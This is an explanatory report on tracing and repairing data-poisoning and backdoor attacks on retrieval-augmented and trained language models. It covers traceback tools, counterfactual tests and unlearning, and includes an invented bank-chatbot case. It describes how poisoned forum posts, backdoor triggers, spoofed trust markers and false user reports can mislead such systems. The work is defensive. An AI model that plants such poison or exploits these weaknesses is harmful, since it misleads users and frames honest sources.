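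The check doesn't catch a backdoor whose trigger is in a retrieved text. Suppose a model has learned to write gibberish whenever it reads a certain phrase, and a web page in its context contains that phrase. Without the page, the model answers normally, so the investigator will correctly conclude that the page set off the gibberish. But the page's author may have quoted the phrase innocently, and the documents that taught the model to react to it are in the training data.

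## What a practical traceback pipeline must provide

A tracing tool does only the middle part of an investigation. Before it runs, someone has to save the evidence and judge whether an attack could have caused the error. After it flags suspect data, someone has to test that data, take it out of use and find out where it came from.

Shan and colleagues require a traceback tool to have high precision, because a false positive can become a false accusation. It also needs high recall, because several parties may have supplied the poison together, and an investigator who finds only part of it may miss some of those parties. The tool must work even when the type of attack and the amount of poison are unknown. They don't require speed, because an investigation begins after the harm and can take hours, whereas a live detector has to decide before the user sees the answer.

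When the model is hosted, the tracing tool can only send queries, and the operator pays for each one, so the pipeline needs a spending limit. RAGOrigin's block search, for example, continues for as long as most of the blocks it has tested reproduce the wrong answer. The operator should set a maximum number of queries in advance and record "no finding" if the search reaches it. The operator should also save the evidence immediately, even if the tracing happens later, because the provider can withdraw the model and the database may change the same day.

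A pipeline that meets these demands has seven steps:

| Step | Input | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the incident | The running system | A record that someone can replay | The log lacks the retrieved texts, or the database has changed |
| Check for ordinary error | The record | A decision whether to trace | Poison passes for a mistake, or a mistake for poison |
| Trace | The record, the database and any access to the model | A list of suspects | The tool misses poison, or names suspects when there are none |
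| Confirm | The suspects and the record | How often the wrong answer appears with and without them | Too few runs, or a model that changed in between |
| Quarantine | The confirmed suspects | A working database and a sealed copy of what left it | Honest texts disappear, or evidence does |
| Trace provenance | The sealed copy and the import logs | A supplier, an account or a breached server | Missing or forged records |
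| Retest | The repaired system and reworded questions | A list of questions that still go wrong | Rewordings too close to the original |

### Preserving the incident

An incident record should contain the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's instructions to the model, the retrieved texts with their ranks, the answer, and the exact versions of the model and the retriever. It should also allow the operator to restore the database as it stood at the time of the incident.

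Saving the retrieved texts with each answer takes little storage. Five texts of 200 words take up about six kilobytes, so a million answers need about six gigabytes. The operator can rebuild any earlier state of the database from an occasional full copy and a log of every addition, change and deletion.

Some gaps in the record do little harm to a trace. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on reports in which a language model had paraphrased the wrong answer, as a user with an imperfect memory might. They also tested it after adding ten relevant texts per question between the incident and the trace. RAGOrigin classified at least 98% of texts correctly in both cases.

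Both tests left the poison in place, though. An attacker who controls a web page can remove the false statement after the attack succeeds, and the next import then overwrites the operator's copy. Because RAGOrigin always flags something, it would probably flag a harmless text once the poisoned one is gone. The snapshot of the database protects against this, so having it matters more than having the user's exact wording.

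An insider could also alter the log. To make this detectable, the operator can store with each entry a hash, which is a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. The operator should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the insider can't reach, because otherwise the insider could recalculate them all. Hashes can't reveal an entry that was already false when the system wrote it.

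### Telling poisoning from an ordinary error

Each of the three main tracing papers proposes a check for incidents that poisoning didn't cause:

| Tool | What the investigator does | Sign of an ordinary error | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues' clustering | Splits the training data once and unlearns each cluster in turn | Unlearning either cluster disturbs the wrong answer | No false alarms |
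| RAGForensics | Traces and removes texts, then asks again | The wrong answer remains | None given |
| RAGOrigin | Asks the model without any retrieved texts | The model gives the same wrong answer | 97% of ordinary errors recognised |

Shan and colleagues reason that an ordinary mistake depends on fine details of the whole model, so forgetting any large part of the training data will disturb it. The same applies to a mistake caused by an evasion attack, which perturbs the input. But a mistake caused by poisoning depends on one cluster of the training data and persists when the model forgets the other. The team tested 100 inputs for each combination of four evasion attacks and five datasets, plus 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset. The tool attributed none of these 2,500 incidents to poisoning. This is a strong result, but the check could dismiss a real attack if the first split put essential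 poison in both clusters.

RAGForensics, by Zhang and colleagues, checks for ordinary errors only after tracing, so the operator has to run a full trace for each one. RAGOrigin checks first, using a single query. Zhang and colleagues tested this check on 100 ordinary errors from each dataset, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often it dismisses a real attack. It would do so if the attacker planted a false answer that the model already gave on its own.

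Even the remaining 3% can outnumber the attacks if attacks are rare. Suppose users report 1,000 wrong answers, and attacks caused ten of them. The check lets through about 30 of the 990 ordinary errors and, at best, all ten attacks. Three quarters of the resulting traces concern incidents without an attacker, and RAGOrigin flags at least one text in each. A tool that scores 99% in tests where every incident is an attack can therefore still produce mostly false positives in use.

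The two retrieval checks also show only whether the error came from the database, not whether someone planted it there, so both could flag an outdated but honest article as poison.

### Confirming the suspects

If the error seems to come from the data, the investigator picks a tracing method that fits the available access. Someone with the parameters and the training data can use a gradient method, someone who can only query can use RAGForensics or RAGOrigin, and someone with only the saved prompt can use a context method. Each method produces a list of suspect data. The investigator then runs a counterfactual test, removing the suspect data and checking whether the wrong answer disappears.

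Asking once is not enough, because hosted models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose the wrong answer appears in 30% of runs. Even if the investigator removed the wrong texts, a single new run would have a 70% chance of looking clean. The chance of n clean runs in a row is

0.7ⁿ

which is about 3% for ten runs and 0.08% for twenty. The investigator therefore needs to measure how often the wrong answer appears before removing anything. The rarer it is, the more runs the test needs.

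The provider may also update the model between the two sets of runs. A fixed version name helps, but it's safer to put the suspect data back and run the test a third time. If the wrong answer returns, an update probably wasn't the reason it disappeared.

When an investigator removes suspect texts, the retriever replaces them with the next texts in its ranking, and one of these may contain the right answer. The wrong answer could then disappear because of the new text, even if the suspects had little effect. To separate the two effects, the investigator can run the saved prompt with the suspects cut out and not replaced. The version with replacements is still worth running because it shows what users will get after the repair.

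### Quarantine and repair

The operator should move texts confirmed as suspect to storage the retriever can't access, but not delete them, because they are evidence and some may turn out to be legitimate. A sealed copy should keep each text with its source, its import date and the incidents it contributed to.

Removing poisoned data doesn't guarantee correct answers. After Zhang and colleagues removed everything RAGForensics flagged, the attacks mostly failed, but the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. The rate was lowest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and highest on MS-MARCO.

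Zhang and colleagues propose a fix for the second problem. The operator finds the correct answer, has a language model turn it into a short statement, and puts a special marker around it. The user's question goes into the database as a stand-in for the statement, so that similar questions retrieve the statement. New instructions tell the model to rely only on the marked text if there is exactly one such text. With this fix, the system answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly.

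This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested the repair on the same questions for which they had just supplied the answers. An attacker who learns the marker can also add it to a planted text, and if two marked texts contradict each other, the instructions tell the model to follow whichever comes first. An operator who uses this repair should at least strip the marker from all incoming texts. Correcting the source document is slower but avoids this vulnerability.

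### From the text to its source

With good import records, an operator can trace a flagged text to a supplier, an account or a server. Shan and colleagues point out that this can reveal an unreliable vendor or a weak point in the data pipeline, so the operator can drop the vendor or secure the server.

Provenance can also help the operator find poisoned texts that target questions no one has reported yet. If an attacker planted texts for many questions from the same account, the operator can find the rest by looking up what else that account contributed.

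The counterfactual test can show that a text caused an answer, but not that its author meant to deceive anyone. The author may have written something that was true at the time, misremembered a figure or made a joke that the model repeated as fact. Sometimes the text is correct and the model produced a wrong answer from it. The incident file should therefore record "caused the error" and "planted on purpose" in separate fields, and a tracing tool should fill in only the first.

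Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. A text may open with the exact question users ask, as PoisonedRAG's texts do, but so do FAQ pages. Several new accounts may post the same claim within an hour because they are coordinating an attack or because they are all reacting to the same news story. An instruction addressed to an AI model is harder to explain innocently, but someone other than the account's owner may have posted it using a stolen password. Whoever confirms the findings needs to see these innocent explanations too.

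An operator should still remove an outdated article from the database, or at least display its date. The operator can remove a text for being wrong without deciding why its author wrote it, so quarantine can require less proof than an accusation.

### Retesting with other wordings

A repair that works for one question can fail when the question is reworded, because the new wording changes the ranking and may bring up a planted text that was previously too far down to matter. The investigator should test the repair with several wordings that real users might choose, including longer and vaguer ones. A language model can suggest rewordings, but the operator's logs are a better source because they contain questions people actually asked.

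If a reworded question brings back the wrong answer, the investigator treats it as a new incident and traces it too. The operator should also retest a few questions on the same subject that the system answered correctly before the repair, in case the quarantine removed a text those answers depended on.

### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A bank's chatbot answers questions using the bank's help pages and posts from its customer forum. A user asks which number to call to block a stolen card and gets a number that doesn't belong to the bank. The user reports the answer, and the operator restores the database from the log and replays the question 40 times.

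The retriever returns five texts. The first, second and fourth are forum posts containing the false number. The third is the official help page with the correct number, and the fifth is about card delivery. RAGForensics examines nine texts and flags the three forum posts and another at rank 8. That post didn't reach the model, so it had no part in this incident, but it would have moved up to fifth place once the other three were removed.

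| Test | Runs with the false number |
|---|---|
| Restored database, nothing removed | 12 of 40 |
| No retrieved texts at all | 0 of 40 |
| Four flagged texts removed | 0 of 40 |
| Four other texts removed instead | 14 of 40 |
| All texts put back | 11 of 40 |
| Flagged texts removed, ten new wordings | 3 of 40 |
| A fifth text also removed, same wordings | 0 of 40 |

The second row suggests that the model didn't learn the number in training. The third and fifth together show that the flagged texts matter and that the model probably didn't change during the test. If removing them had done nothing and the true rate was 30%, the chance of 40 clean runs would have been less than one in a million. The fourth row is a control, which shows that removing just any four texts doesn't help. (The operator left the official page in place for this, since removing it would have made the false number more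 likely.)

All three failures in the sixth row occur when the question is worded "my card was taken on holiday". This wording retrieves a fifth post that contains the false number and ranked 31st for the original question. A new trace finds the post, and the failures stop.

Even with zero failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Because a failure could cost customers their savings, the bank should want about 300 runs without one, which would bring that limit down to 1%.

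The forum's records then show that four of the five posts came from accounts created on the same evening. The fifth, at rank 4, came from a customer who had been a member for six years and had copied the number from one of the other posts to help somebody. Her post contributed as much to the error as the others did. The bank quarantines all five posts, closes the four new accounts and tells her what happened. It still doesn't know who opened those accounts, but the phone number is a better lead because the police can ask the phone company who uses it. The bank also stops using forum posts to answer questions about contact details, a restriction that would have prevented the attack.

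### False reports

An attacker could misuse the feedback button that starts an investigation by reporting false incidents to get legitimate documents removed from the database. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but assume that users report honestly.

Suppose the fraudsters in the invented case report the bank's real number as wrong. RAGForensics has its judge model ignore whether the reported answer is true, so the judge should flag the official help page because it leads to that answer. RAGOrigin's check for ordinary errors doesn't prevent this. The model can't give the bank's number without the help page, so the check attributes the answer to the database. The counterfactual test also implicates the page, because the answer disappears when the operator removes it. The chatbot then loses the one text that protected its users, even though every step worked as designed.

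The missing step is to check, using sources outside the database, whether the reported answer was wrong, ideally before running a trace. Comparing the report with the log also helps, but it catches only people who report an answer the system never gave. The number of reports is poor evidence because one attacker can send many. An operator can also require a person to approve each removal of a text from a trusted source. This slows down the repair in the rare case where an attacker has got into a trusted source.

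False flags are harder to arrange when the poison is in the training data than when it is in retrieval data, where pressing a button may be enough. Shan and colleagues note that to frame an innocent supplier, an attacker would need access to the training data and would have to craft an input that both fools the model and misleads the trace.

### Attacks without a chosen answer

The tracing tools for retrieval look for texts that lead to one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack aims to make the system give wrong answers of any kind, so there is no particular answer to trace. Zhang and colleagues say RAGForensics can't trace such attacks because a random wrong answer gives too little information about which texts produced it. In their later paper, on RAGOrigin, they describe the problem as unexplored.

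Attacks of this kind are older than neural-network poisoning. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls them availability attacks and describes an early one against spam filters. The attackers sent spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate emails. The filters learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. Investigators would have learned little about the cause from any single blocked message.

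NIST notes that poisoning attacks that sharply lower a model's accuracy are usually easy to detect for that reason. For a retrieval system, this suggests starting the traceback from a fall in accuracy instead of a single incident. The operator keeps a few hundred questions with known answers and regularly tests the system on them. If the share of correct answers falls, for example from 90% to 70%, the operator removes the newest imports one batch at a time and looks for the batch whose removal restores accuracy.

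NIST describes a similar idea for training data, in which a developer adds each example on trial and rejects it if the model's accuracy drops. When accuracy falls, the operator can restore the database to an earlier date and add the later batches again in order, testing after each one. This narrows down when the damage began, and the import records for that period show which sources to examine. Testing batches takes less work than testing single texts, but it can fail if the attacker spread the poison over many batches. The trace would be rough, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

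### When the poison is in the parameters

An operator can completely delete a poisoned text from a retrieval database within seconds, but poison that a model has learned is much harder to remove. The developer can retrain the model without the poisoned data or use unlearning, which ideally gives the same result as retraining (*Delta-Influence*, 2024).

Unlearning works well as a test in Shan and colleagues' tool, where the model only has to react differently to one known input, but a repair has to hold for every input the attacker might use. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tried to make poisoned models forget their poisoned training data. They concluded that unlearning can't fully clean such a model, because effects of the attack remain in its internal representations and its boundaries between labels.

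Other results are more mixed. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, and found that unlearning reduced the damage but no method removed it completely. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a significant recovery with a new method, even with up to half of the examples poisoned. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison, tested what appears to be the same method, called PGU. It preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 poisoned examples, but not 5,000. *MUBox* also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

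These papers partly measure different things. Swapped labels lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a recovery in accuracy is reasonable evidence of repair. A backdoor like the one in the traffic-sign classifier hardly affects ordinary inputs, so good accuracy after unlearning would be almost no evidence that the yellow square had stopped working. A developer has to test the repaired model on inputs with the trigger and with variations of it. If the incident didn't reveal a trigger, the developer can at least test the original input.

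The experiments in *MUBox* also assume that the developer knows which examples are poisoned. After a real trace, the developer usually knows only some of them. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that even retraining from scratch fails in this case, because the new model learns the same backdoor from the undiscovered poison. Their unlearning method tries to remove the whole trigger using only the known part of the poison. It lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

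Whether retraining works depends on how many poisoned examples remain, not on the share the tool found. A tool with 97% recall would miss 15 of 500 planted documents, far below the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker planted 10,000, it would miss 300, and the backdoor could well return. The developer doesn't know how many were planted, so the only way to find out whether the backdoor is gone is to retrain and test again.

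Retraining requires the complete training data without the suspect examples, the original code and settings, and enough computing power for at least one full run. The developer also has to rebuild any model fine-tuned from the poisoned one. This takes hours for a small classifier. For a large language model, it may cost so much that a developer first tries unlearning, or a filter that blocks inputs containing the trigger. A filter leaves the backdoor in place and stops only the triggers it recognises, but it can protect users while the developer repairs the model.

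### Dividing the work

When one company runs the model and another runs the application, neither can complete the whole pipeline alone. The application company is best placed to save the question, the retrieved texts and the state of its database. It is also best placed to trace and quarantine its own texts and check their sources. If the model provider also does the searching, it has to supply the full list of results and their ranks.

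The model provider should give each model version a fixed name, announce changes, and keep withdrawn versions available for replays for some months. It should also let customers repeat a question without retrieved texts, stored memories or hidden instructions, and take over the investigation if the wrong answer still appears. If a customer fine-tuned the model, the provider could supply influence scores for the customer's fine-tuning examples.

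After an attack, a model provider has a reason to blame the customer's database, and the customer has a reason to blame the model. They can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance which tests to run, how many times to run them, and what result would pass the case to the other side. Each should be able to repeat any test that doesn't need secret data. An outside auditor could check the tests that do, such as a search of the provider's training data, without publishing the data. The contract should also set how long each side keeps its records, because a six-month-old incident is hard to trace if one side deletes everything after thirty days.

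The records need limits because users' questions can contain medical or financial details, and the customer may not want to send its internal documents to the provider. Keeping short records for all answers and full ones only for reported incidents would reduce the risk, but the full record must then be recoverable when an incident is reported. The pipeline can make this possible without copying the retrieved text for every answer by storing each text once and putting its identifier in the log.

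### What official guidance asks for

None of the main official documents describes a complete traceback pipeline, but several call for parts of one. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance, so it does not require anyone to keep a log. NIST says that developers who have cleaned a dataset may protect it with mechanisms that record its origin and attest that nobody has altered it. This would cover poison added after the screening, since the altered dataset would no longer match its record.

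The joint guidance *AI Data Security* is closer to what an investigator needs. The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 with partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It treats maliciously modified data as a main risk and advises organisations to track where their data came from, check its integrity with hashes, and authenticate changes with digital signatures. It is also voluntary. An operator who followed it would have good records of each text's origin, but would still have to log which texts the retriever returned for each answer.

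The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on logging and security apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned. For most systems it doesn't specify the events in detail, so a log could probably comply without containing the retrieved texts or their ranks. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. Responding to and resolving an attack can reasonably include tracing, but the article doesn't prescribe a method. A text planted in a retrieval database isn't training data, though the article's general requirement of resilience against tampering should cover it.

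These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An operator who waits until then to start logging won't be able to replay earlier incidents.
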